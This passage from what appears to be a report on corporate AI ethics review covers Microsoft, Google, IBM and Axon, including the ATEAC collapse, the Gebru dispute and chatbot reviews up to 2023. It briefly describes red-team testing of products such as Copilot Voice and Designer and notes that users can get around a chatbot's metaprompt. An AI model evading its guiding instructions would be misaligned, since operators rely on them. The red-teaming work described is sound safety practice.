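In other cases, the product may not have been good enough. Software that can't reliably read emotions is a poor product as well as an unethical one, and it could have failed an ordinary quality check. IBM's fever detector would have competed with a person checking by hand. The lending refusal is harder to explain this way, because the people selling the technology wanted the business and the objection concerned applicants who were not Google's customers. The same is true of the limits on Custom Neural Voice,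 most of which protect people whose voices others might want to copy.

### The changes made before launch

The companies' best reply is that refusal is the rarest outcome of a review, and that reviews have most of their effect through the changes teams make before launch. This is reasonable, because even an excellent review process might refuse very few projects if reviewers saw them early and teams could fix the problems.

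Google's first 100 reviews led it to modify its research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading software, VentureBeat reported in 2018. In 2021 a research team wanted to release 100,000 images labeled with the apparent gender and age of the people in them. The labels would help others test their software for bias, but were themselves sensitive. Reviewers approved the release on condition that the team publish a data card explaining the dataset's limitations.

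Google's image generators offer better evidence, because outsiders can see what concerned the reviewers, how the team tested that concern and why the restriction changed. Before relaxing the early ban on pictures of people, researchers generated 20,000 artificial faces to see whether an existing filter could pick out the photorealistic ones. It worked well, so only photorealistic faces stayed banned.

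Microsoft's later reports contain similar cases. Before the company launched Copilot Voice in 2024, Sensitive Uses reviewers arranged for internal and external testers to attack it. According to Microsoft, the review led the product team to add a check that blocks speech that differs too much from the voices on offer, so that the assistant can't imitate a real person. The 2026 report describes a review of Copilot Health, which found that people often leave out important facts. For example, somebody who asks about a sore calf may not mention a recent long flight. The team therefore designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions.

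These accounts make it plausible that reviews improved many more products than they stopped, but it is hard to know what the product teams would have done by themselves. A competent health team would probably have thought of follow-up questions without the Office of Responsible AI. The voice check is less obvious, and a reviewer who had spent two years on Custom Neural Voice would be well placed to ask for it. The changes also varied in size, from adding a data card to banning lifelike faces, which removes a whole class of misuse.

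It also matters whether a change worked. Microsoft had NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, try to make its Designer image tool illustrate false political stories. Of the 275 images produced, about 12% were problematic. Microsoft then improved its filters, repeated the prompts that had produced problematic images, and reported that 3.6% of the new images were problematic. Microsoft ran the second test itself, but the figures measure the harm that the filters were meant to prevent.

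The results for Smart Impression, the radiology tool whose drafts need a doctor's sign-off, are less informative. The reviewers had required the sign-off in case the tool invented a finding. By the end of its public trial, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with at most minor edits. Microsoft treats this as a sign of quality, and it may be one, but the acceptance rate would also be high if tired radiologists had stopped checking.

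## Why did Google's outside council collapse, and did others do better?

Almost everyone who decided the cases described so far worked for the company under review. In 2019 Google appointed an eight-person council to bring in outside opinion, but closed it nine days later, before it had met. The choice of one member had set off a protest, and closing the council was easy because no Google decision depended on it. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside board that influenced its products for four years, until the chief executive announced a new weapon without consulting the board.

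### From 26 March to 4 April 2019

Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president of global affairs, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) at a conference in San Francisco on 26 March 2019. According to Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), the council would consider hard questions raised by the AI Principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. It would meet four times that year, starting in April.

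Five members were academics: Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy; Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician; De Kai, a specialist in language technology; Joanna Bryson, who works on AI and psychology; and Luciano Floridi, a philosopher. William Burns was a former US deputy secretary of state. Dyan Gibbens ran Trumbull, a drone company with defence customers. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

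Critics on Twitter objected to James at once. The week before, she had attacked the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination on grounds including sexual orientation and gender identity. When someone asked about James, Bryson replied that she knew worse about one of the other members. She added that Google had told her it needed diversity to convince society broadly, including Republicans, according to PinkNews' *Google appoints ‘transphobic’ conservative to AI ethics board* (2019).

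Acquisti announced his withdrawal in a tweet that weekend. MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019) dates the tweet to Saturday 30 March, while *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) dates it a day later. He wrote only that he didn't believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion.

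On 1 April a group of employees published an open letter calling on Google to remove James. In the letter, which Gizmodo reproduced in full, they argued that AI does most damage to people who are already marginalised, for instance when it fails to recognise trans people, and that Google had endorsed James's views by appointing her. By 5:30 p.m. New York time that day, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed.

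Gibbens's appointment revived the dispute over Project Maven, the drone contract that Google had agreed the year before not to renew. Piper mentions petitions to remove both Gibbens and James in *Google’s brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart*, but the published letter names only James.

The members soon began arguing in public about whether to stay. Floridi called the invitation to James "a grave error" and recommended that Google remove her if she did not resign, but he kept his own seat.

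On 4 April Google told Vox it was ending the council. It said ATEAC could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions. By then nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside supporters had signed the letter, according to Common Dreams (2019). The council's members, described in The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019), had never had the chance to meet.

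### What the council could have done

ATEAC was an advisory body, so Google's executive council would still have decided the hard cases. Bryson (2019) writes in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that its outside members were never meant to have executive control.

She says the council would have spent a whole day at its first meeting on a "stress test" of Google's draft policy on face recognition. That was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from each member, which implies a commitment of about four days a year at most. Nobody could supervise Google's AI work in four days, though that might be enough time to find flaws in a few policies.

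Bryson already wanted to know whether the draft policy covered only faces, or also software that learns about people from their posture, speech, laughter, or the way they use a pen on a tablet. If it covered only faces, a product team could comply with the policy and still build something just as intrusive.

Google was already dealing with the subject, having held back a general face recognition service the year before. It planned to publish a summary of the council's discussions and encouraged members to share general lessons. But it did not promise to respond to their recommendations, so the public would have learned little about how Google used the council's advice.

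### Why it fell apart

The most direct explanation for the collapse is the choice of members, since James was the reason for the petition. Google told Bryson it wanted people who knew things Google didn't, came from varied backgrounds, spoke bluntly, and would listen and change their minds. Bryson thought Google had assembled exactly the council it wanted.

Google may also have had a political motive. MIT Technology Review suggests that Google chose James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, and notes that Sundar Pichai met President Trump at about the time of the announcement. What Google told Bryson about Republicans fits this reading, as does James's own account. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) mentions reports that Google suppressed conservative voices and says the invitation reassured her that the company wanted to treat a wide range of views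 fairly.

If that was the purpose, removing James would have offended the people Google had hoped to win over. Keeping her would have prolonged the fight with its staff. Google closed the council instead, and James still accused it of giving in to "a rage mob".

Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, objected instead that ATEAC had only one philosopher. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, which collects the views of a dozen or so specialists, he compares it to a law council with a single lawyer. This is a little unfair to Bryson, who had worked on AI ethics on and off since 1996. Bryson answers that ATEAC was never an ethics board and that its members were supposed to know different things.

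Other critics blamed the council's lack of power. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) calls membership an "unpaid, toothless position". Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness said that such a group must have authority to refuse projects. This lack of power was a good reason to expect little from ATEAC, but it doesn't explain why the council collapsed in nine days. In their letter, the employees did not ask Google to give the council more power, and a council that included James and could block products would probably have alarmed them more.

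Google might have avoided the fight by talking to its staff first. Liz Fong-Jones, a former employee who signed the letter, told Kowitt that employees had been asking Google to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI. Google also had plenty of warning that its staff would protest, since thousands had opposed Maven and about 20,000 had walked out in late 2018 over Google's handling of sexual harassment.

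Google also told the members little. Ellen Pao, the founder of the diversity organisation Project Include, said it was "a huge mistake" not to tell people whom they would be working with. Bryson's account partly supports this, as she describes an email that "finally revealed" the other names. Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, pointed out that Google never explained how it had picked the members. A few conversations with employees would almost certainly have uncovered the objection to James, and Google could then have chosen someone else or prepared a defence of its choice.

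The organised opposition to the council came mainly from Google's own staff. About six in seven of the people who signed the petition on the first day worked for Google, and the employees' share was slightly higher by the end. James blames the collapse on pressure from both inside and outside the company, and outsiders did make membership unpleasant by flooding the members with demands to justify staying.

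### Was anything lost?

Google still had its face recognition policy, but no outsiders had tested it. Bryson believed this would make everyone less safe, including the disadvantaged groups in whose name people had attacked the council. She also thought the members might have reached a consensus that Google could act on. In a 2024 postscript, she quotes a passage about how Trump's allies had criticised the Heritage Foundation under James, and notes that under James's successor it wrote Project 2025, a plan for a second Trump presidency. She seems to imply that James was a more moderate conservative than her critics supposed.

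Technology writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any ethics panel's advice stopping a company from doing what the market demanded, and he thought it might be for the best that the "fig leaf" of Google's council was gone. Meg Leta Jones, who teaches at Georgetown University, argued that serving on an ethics board is nobody's main job, and that such boards offer insight at best and cover for companies at worst. She wanted companies to face opponents with power instead of friendly advisers.

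The two sides were partly judging different things. Greenfield and Jones doubted that a council could restrain Google, while Bryson claimed only that eight well-informed people could improve a draft policy, which is much easier to believe. Their advice would have helped only if Google had changed the policy in response. Vox suggested that a future board publish specific recommendations and that Google say whether it had followed them and why, which would make Google's response visible.

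### DeepMind's two outside bodies

Google had already promised an ethics board once, to the London AI laboratory DeepMind, when it bought the company in January 2014. Google did not announce who sat on the board, and the board is not known to have published anything, so outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything. In 2019 a source told *1843*, a magazine published by The Economist, that a contract signed before the sale gave the board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If so, the board had a stronger legal position than any other body in this comparison, but its control covered a technology that did not yet exist.

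DeepMind's health division was much more open. In 2016 it invited prominent outsiders to examine its work with British hospitals. Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, chaired this Independent Review Panel. The division's main product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors to signs of kidney injury, and a London hospital trust had handed over about 1.6 million patients' records for the project.

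For its 2017 report, the panel brought in specialists to test the security of DeepMind's systems. In its 2018 report, it pressed the company to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel ended just as its questions about Google became most urgent.

### Axon's board

Axon's board also met with protest when the company set it up in 2018. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, and critics published an open letter about the board's membership and rules. The members attached that letter to their first report and looked for new members with experience the board lacked. Axon had picked the first members itself, but the board suggested later ones.

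*First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes a board that advised on products rather than approving them. Members sent detailed questions to Axon's engineers, and the company never refused them information. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of two full meetings, and the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided staff. ATEAC's members would have been unpaid and, as far as is known, would have had no staff of their own.

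Axon's presentations took up so much of the early meetings that little time remained for discussion, and on one occasion board members learned about a product only shortly before they had to discuss it. Axon then began sending short videos and other material in advance, and planned meetings around its development schedule. The members came to think it essential to see a product before design began, because a company can still change it easily then.

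Axon's board members had to sign confidentiality agreements. They could discuss any product once Axon had made it public, but not one that never reached production. This let Axon speak freely with the board about unfinished ideas. It also meant that if the board talked the company out of a bad idea early, the public might never find out.

In its best-known success, Axon's AI ethics board concluded in 2019 that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify putting it on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. Members say their advice also led the company to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. The Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work* reports that in 2020 Axon accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a licence-plate reader for police cars. Members have an incentive to think their work mattered, but they also acknowledged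 that Axon had rejected some of their advice.

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. The members spent more than a year on it, considering only the most promising use, in which police would use the drone on an armed person instead of shooting them. They designed a trial with strict safeguards. For example, a supervisor would have to unlock the weapon before each use, and local legislators would have to authorise the programme.

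The board voted eight to four against the trial, even assuming that Axon adopted every safeguard. Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues explain the reasoning on both sides in *Axon's Project ION* (2023). American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and the four supporters thought the drone could reduce that number substantially. The majority took this seriously but didn't trust police forces to follow the rules. There are about 18,000 forces of very uneven quality, and officers dismissed by one often find work at another.

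Less than three weeks after the vote, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings in schools. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never evaluated this use and heard about the plan shortly before the public did. The plan would also involve extensive camera surveillance, which the board had warned against for years. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, told The Markup that he had "begged" Rick Smith, the chief executive, not to go public without consulting the board (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

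Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the trial, so at least one of those who resigned had voted for it, and disagreement about the weapon can't fully explain the resignations. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the nine accept that they were only advisers but object that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them.

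Smith halted the project the same day, according to *Company halts plans for Taser drone* (Balsamo, 2022). The members' resignation had stopped it within hours, after their vote had failed to. But by April 2023 Axon was again describing weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. It had not shipped any Taser drones to customers by the time of its 2022–23 annual report.

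Axon also replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which advises on a limited number of products each year. One of the company's executive vice presidents leads it. In 2023, The Markup found no reports from the new council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports were gone.

### Access, publication, launches and survival

| Outside body | Access to information | Right to publish | Say over launches | Who could dissolve it |
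|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEAC, 2019 | What Google chose to bring to four meetings | Members could share general lessons; Google planned a summary | None | Google, which did |
| DeepMind's promised board, from 2014 | Unknown | No known reports | Reportedly control of any future artificial general intelligence; no known use | Unknown |
| DeepMind Health's panel, 2016 to 2018 | Good enough to commission its own security tests | Yes; two annual reports | None | The company; it ended when Streams moved to Google |
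| Axon's board, 2018 to 2022 | Extensive, until Axon bypassed it over school drones | Yes, on products already public | Advice only | Axon in practice, but most members resigned first |

None of these bodies is known to have had the power to stop an ordinary product. Companies could give outsiders that power, and Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* includes overseeing the release of models among the jobs such a board could do. A company may reasonably hesitate to give this power to part-time advisers who don't answer to its shareholders, and the advisers would need far more than four days a year to use it well.

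Neither the health panel nor Axon's board had a veto, so their most useful power was the right to publish, since a company can ignore private advice without public consequences. Axon's former board members could explain what they had voted on and why, and their 2023 report gave lawmakers and other companies a detailed case against armed police drones. They could do this only because Axon had already announced its plan. If the company had quietly dropped the idea, the confidentiality agreements would have limited what they could reveal without its consent.

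Good access also depended on the company's continued cooperation. Axon answered the board's questions for years but left it out of the most important decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine, concluded that ethics needs law as a backstop. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, found it "very problematic" that the public relied on companies to set up such boards at all.

Axon's board still did better than ATEAC, which weakens the argument that a council without a veto is bound to be useless. But Axon sold a fairly small range of products, mostly to police forces, so a dozen people could learn the business. Google's council would have had to deal with everything from search to medical research.

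### What Google used instead

Google did not replace ATEAC with a similar standing council. It relied more on outside specialists for advice on particular questions, while its own reviewers and executives still made the decisions.

One method of outside review was the human-rights assessment, in which an outside organisation examines whom a product could harm and recommends safeguards. In 2019 Google commissioned Business for Social Responsibility to assess its tool for recognising celebrities. Google restricted the tool to approved customers and allowed celebrities to opt out of the database. Business for Social Responsibility published a summary, so outsiders could compare its advice with the product.

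An assessment like this can go deeper than a quarterly meeting, because specialists spend their time on one product. It also avoids the problem that ended ATEAC, since Google doesn't have to defend a list of well-known members to its staff. But Google chooses the product, the assessor and the questions. ATEAC's members might have asked about something Google had not thought to raise, as Bryson intended to. An assessor hired to assess one product has less opportunity to do that, and can't resign from a council if Google ignores the advice.

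## How much power did reviewers have inside their companies?

Outside advisers like Axon's could resign in protest and keep their main jobs. Reviewers employed by the company had more say over individual products and deals, but they depended on it for pay and promotions. At Microsoft, Google and IBM, they could delay or refuse a case that reached them, but they had less control over which cases reached them. Senior executives could also overrule them without telling anyone outside the company.

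### Who could decide what

The table compares the three companies between about 2018 and 2022.

| | Microsoft | Google | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did teams have to submit their work? | Yes, for Sensitive Uses, but the team judged whether its product was one | Yes for research papers, Cloud and some sensitive research; most consumer teams could choose | Yes for risky client work, but a focal point could settle a case without the board |
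| Who made the final decision? | The Office of Responsible AI within its rules; top executives in the hardest cases | The reviewers or committee concerned; the executive council (ATRC) in hard cases | The board, under a committee of senior executives |
| Could anyone overturn a refusal? | Top executives could; how often they did is not public | The ATRC could; how often it did is not public | The executive committee presumably could; not public |
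| Who set reviewers' budgets and promotions? | Managers nominated the part-time Champs; the rest is not public | Not public | Board members ran their own departments; the rest is not public |
| Would outsiders learn of an override? | No known duty to tell them | No known duty to tell them; some staff spoke to reporters | No known duty to tell them |

A hypothetical example shows why the first row matters so much. Suppose a company is working on 100 products that a careful reviewer would refuse. Teams submit 60 of them, the reviewers refuse 45, and executives overturn 5 of the refusals, so the process stops 40 products. If executives never overturned a refusal, it would stop 45. If teams had to submit all 100, and reviewers and executives made decisions at the same rates as before, the reviewers would refuse 75 and about 67 of the refusals would stand. Compulsory submission would stop far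 more products than a veto that executives couldn't overturn, provided the reviewers could keep up with the extra work.

Nobody outside these companies knows how often reviewers were overruled. The best-known report of an override comes from early 2023, when companies were racing to release chatbots, and it became public only because employees disclosed it.

The companies have published least about budgets and promotions. A reviewer may hesitate to refuse a product if the executive in charge of it also influences next year's staffing. The best evidence on this comes from researchers' interviews with people doing the work.

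### What responsible-AI staff told researchers

*Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people at well-known technology companies with more than 1,000 employees, as well as fieldwork and written sources. It calls these people "ethics owners" because, in company jargon, someone who "owns" a project coordinates it across departments.

Nearly all the ethics owners said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They disagreed about where in the company the job belonged and which executive it should report to. When they met, they nearly always discussed how to include some measure of ethics in annual staff reviews. One of them said employees' incentives were revenue, launches and clicks. A senior leader in a research division said people would ignore an ethics process they saw as a useless roadblock, because they didn't have to follow it.

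Metcalf and colleagues trace these difficulties to three beliefs common in the industry: that the most talented people should make the decisions, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solutions. They worry that a company with these beliefs will answer criticism with a checklist or software and treat the problem as solved. Their explanation is plausible but harder to test than what the owners said about their jobs.

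For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on responsible AI alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Some volunteers did not know how to present this work in their performance evaluations. Most companies acted only when the press, regulators or lawyers gave them a reason to. To get attention in meetings, some staff asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

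A few of the organisations had internal review boards and ways to escalate problems to management. But Rakova and colleagues found that accountability usually depended on how senior and well connected the person raising the problem was. Some of the people they interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020.

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) shows the personal risk most clearly. It draws on 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics staff, and about 40 hours of observation at talks and other events. Four of the interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics.

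Most colleagues were friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money. If a fairness test needed new data, the ethics staff might have to persuade a product team to pay for it from its own budget. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Frequent reorganisations could also undo months of relationship-building, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

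A man the researchers call Dave started his company's AI ethics work and later left. He expected that if a serious problem came up near a launch, he would have to be the whistleblower, and he had no protection. Interviewees also said that people from marginalised backgrounds were often at greater risk, because their experience of discrimination made them more likely to speak up.

A small minority of interviewees described a stronger review process. Their companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project, and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They mostly liked this process, which sounds very much like Microsoft's, although Ali and colleagues name no companies.

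None of the three studies can fill the gaps in the table, because the researchers kept the employers anonymous. They found many interviewees through personal contacts and referrals. People with complaints may be more willing to talk, which would make conditions look worse than they were. But Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, so some of the worst stories may be missing.

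### Have things improved since?

Responsible-AI work has become more established in some ways. For *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working in the industry, published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, individual enthusiasts mostly improvised the work. Since 2023, researchers have more often found dedicated jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. Good documentation counts towards some employees' performance targets, which partly answers the complaint from Rakova's volunteers. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

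More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Recent papers still describe understaffed teams, and staff often meet resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 study of AI professionals, also reports emotional and moral fatigue where ethics depends on the resolve of isolated individuals.

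The figure of 120 refers to papers, not companies, and many researchers may have set out to find obstacles. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which makes its unflattering conclusion about the industry somewhat more credible. The newer evidence suggests that companies have made the job more formal without giving the people who do it much more power to delay a launch.

### Google's check on research papers

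The best-documented open conflict between a company and its ethics staff was over publications rather than products. A product review can protect the public by keeping a harmful system off the market, but a strict publication review can make a company less accountable because it limits what the public learns.

Google already checked its scientists' papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. In 2020 it added a review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). There were dozens of these subjects, including face analysis, China, the oil industry, systems that recommend content, and bias in Google's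 own services. Google explained on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects were increasingly raising ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

Reuters found three papers that changed after company reviewers intervened:

- A draft on recommendation systems, the kind YouTube uses, raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", though without hiding the real challenges. The authors removed all references to Google products, and the published version says that such systems can promote accurate information and fairness.
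- The authors of a paper on understanding foreign languages softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate.
- Researchers who had shown that language models can reveal personal data and copyrighted text removed a discussion of the legal risks, after more than 100 emails with reviewers.

The third change is the easiest to defend, since a company's lawyers will naturally object when its own staff write a paper suggesting it may be breaking the law. The first two kept readers from learning about weaknesses in products they might use. Google declined to comment on the investigation. Jeff Dean, its head of research, had said its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That shows Google allowed a lot of this research, but not how much of it reviewers had altered.

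### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, a group of about a dozen people who mainly did research. They sometimes influenced products, but separate committees approved launches.

In the autumn of 2020 they and several colleagues wrote a paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed research on the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. It discussed the energy needed to train the models and the difficulty of finding biases in so much text. Google was already using a large language model in its search engine.

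Vice reports that Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it the next day. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told her to withdraw it or remove the names of the Google authors. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru's manager received a list of objections that he could read aloud to her but not send. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper.

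Gebru and Dean gave their accounts in emails to colleagues, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. They disagreed about three things.

Dean wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks' notice. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began writing, and that in two months they had only asked her for updates. Both could be true, since an early warning is not a formal submission. But protesting employees used data from internal reviews to dispute the two-week rule, and somebody at Google had approved the paper.

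Dean criticized the paper's quality, saying that the authors had ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. This was a reason to ask for changes, but a weak reason to demand withdrawal, because authors can usually add missing references. The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper.

The third dispute was over how Gebru left. She offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and made future reviews more transparent; otherwise, she would leave at a later date. The same day, she wrote to an internal mailing list for women that Google was silencing marginalised people and that members should stop writing diversity documents because nobody was accountable for acting on them. Kacholia refused the conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing the message to the list. Gebru says Google fired her for that message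 (Fortune, 2020), while Dean told staff that the company had accepted her resignation. "Resignation" is at best an incomplete description, because she had set conditions for staying and Google decided that she would go at once.

Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review (2020).

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential business documents out of the company. Simonite's sources said she had used a script to collect notes from her work email about alleged discrimination. Her lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. These accounts are compatible, since she could have broken a security rule while gathering evidence for a genuine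 complaint.

It is still unclear who first objected to the paper. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that a group including product leaders had found it unacceptable. Dean wrote that a team from several departments had reviewed it and that he and Kacholia made the decision. Gebru had told Dean and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on the ATRC, about the paper in advance. Dean said he would learn from reading it and Croak asked for a copy, but the decision still went against it.

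The dispute shows that executives could try to stop criticism of a commercially valuable technology from reaching the public, and could keep a paper's author from learning who had criticized it. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as the research came closer to search and advertising. But the dispute doesn't show that Google ignored a refusal by its product reviewers, and the ATRC's 2021 ruling on large language models suggests that executives took the technology's risks seriously.

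### What Google changed in 2021

In February 2021 Google put Croak in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI, and Dean announced a plan to clarify how papers get approved, NDTV reported when the company's internal investigation ended. Dean apologised for Google's lack of sensitivity in handling the departure, and said that top executives' performance reviews would consider progress on diversity.

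In its update for that year, Google said it had made research review more consistent and transparent "after a prominent researcher left". It said it had also appointed human resources specialists to review certain sensitive departures and more than doubled its staff retention team.

Clearer rules would have helped with the argument over the two-week deadline. Yet a Google source told Simonite that research on sensitive or commercial topics would now need more input from lawyers and product teams. That gives people with a stake in the result a bigger role. None of the changes let a researcher appeal to someone independent of Google.

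### Can insiders be independent?

Critics argue that no internal committee can be independent. Its members work for a company that profits from the products they assess, and if they refuse approval too often, executives can overrule them, cut their budget or move them to another department. Rights activists quoted by Euronews said that companies should not on their own make decisions that affect society so broadly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who studies AI accountability, concluded from Google's treatment of Gebru and Mitchell that "true accountability needs to come from the outside".

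The interviews support part of this argument. Staff evaluations rewarded launches, and people who objected to a launch felt they were risking their careers. Gebru and Mitchell's departures are weaker evidence about product reviews, because they involved a paper, a long-running dispute about discrimination and, in Mitchell's case, an alleged security breach. But Google Cloud's committee did refuse the lending deal, so employees could sometimes act against their employer's commercial interests. Dependence on the company still makes refusals harder, especially when they threaten its main business.

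The usual reply is that independence matters less than timing and trust. An insider can see a design before anyone has built it, look at the data and talk to the engineers. An outsider usually sees the finished product, when changing it is expensive. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had good experiences when they joined a project at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change its direction. Teams that came to them just before a launch had to rush to fix problems, if they could fix them at all.

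Google's Ethical AI team influenced products without any known power to block a launch. One member noticed that Gmail's suggested replies referred to an engineer as "he", and quietly raised it with an engineer on the project. After further discussions, Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions. The team also helped persuade the company to limit its tool for recognising celebrities.

Most of this evidence comes from the advisers, who have reason to remember the advice that worked. None of the three interview studies compares products reviewed early with similar products reviewed late. Teams that ask for advice early may also be the ones most willing to take it, which would mean that timing matters less than this evidence suggests.

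Early advice also works better for improving a product than for stopping one. An adviser to the team behind the rental tool could suggest comparing applicants with foreign and local surnames before anyone trains the model, and the team might agree. But if the adviser concludes that nobody should rank tenants this way, the team has little reason to listen. Several of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had seen cases where the right answer was not to use AI at all. At a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues, several groups wanted people at many levels, from employees to outside board members, to be able to veto a system, with nobody able to overrule them. None of the review bodies at Microsoft, Google or IBM is known to have had a veto that strong.

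Outsiders can speak more freely than employees, but moving the decision outside the company would not solve the problem unless they also had the authority to make the company respond. In a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out. Many of the staff in these studies therefore wanted regulation, partly because a product manager could not easily dismiss an argument based on a legal requirement.

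A veto and early advice can also support each other. One interviewee, a philosopher at a large technology company, thought teams were annoyed mainly because major objections came so late, and wondered why the teams had waited so long to ask. A team that knows a committee can stop its launch has a good reason to talk to the reviewers while the design is still easy to change.

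## How did the reviews cope with large language models up to early 2023?

When a team builds on another company's language model, much of the design is already fixed, so its reviewers have less room to give early advice. Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained. From 2021 the two companies had a joint process, including a review board, for checking such models before release, but in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's prior approval. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Microsoft and Google both hurried to launch chatbots, and no reviewer is known to have delayed either launch.

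### One model, countless uses

Microsoft's reviews started from a product's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. A team can list these in an afternoon for software that scores job interviews, but the list for a chatbot could include most of what people type into it.

People may use the same chatbot for trivial tasks and for ones that affect someone's health. Microsoft's own examples for GPT-4 are writing captions for holiday photos and researching a medical procedure. Some users will also ask about a tenancy or a criminal charge, so almost any general chatbot is a Sensitive Use if the criteria are read literally. The criteria could still trigger a review of a chatbot, but they no longer helped reviewers much in deciding what to examine.

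Large language models are also harder to test. To compare two groups of applicants in video and phone interviews, the makers of the interview tool need four measurements, one for each group in each format. A chatbot with 200 common tasks in 20 languages would have 4,000 combinations to test before comparing groups of users, and many of the tasks have no correct answer to score against.

Microsoft also had less control over the model because OpenAI had trained it. The Bing team could hardly withhold approval for training that was already done, or choose the training data, but it could change what surrounded the model, such as the filters, the search results and the metaprompt. Microsoft's *RAI for the new Bing April 2023* (2023) describes a metaprompt as a program that guides the system's behaviour, for instance with an instruction to reply in the user's preferred language. Such instructions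 don't remove an ability from the model, so a user who gets around them may find behaviour the product team never saw.

Microsoft examined the model separately from the product built on it. By attacking the model on its own, testers learn what it can do and which products it might suit. They also attack the finished product to find failures that its safeguards don't prevent. Testers have to repeat their attempts because the same prompt can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time.

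### Aether's studies of Copilot and GPT-4

Aether, Microsoft's advisory committee, organised Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spent weeks to months on a single emerging technology. According to *Aether Committee*, two influential studies covered GPT-4 and GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, before their release.

The experts examined what each system could do and how it might misbehave. They recommended safeguards, further research and continuing reviews, and gave the product teams their guidance months before the systems became generally available. Microsoft's senior leaders also received the results.

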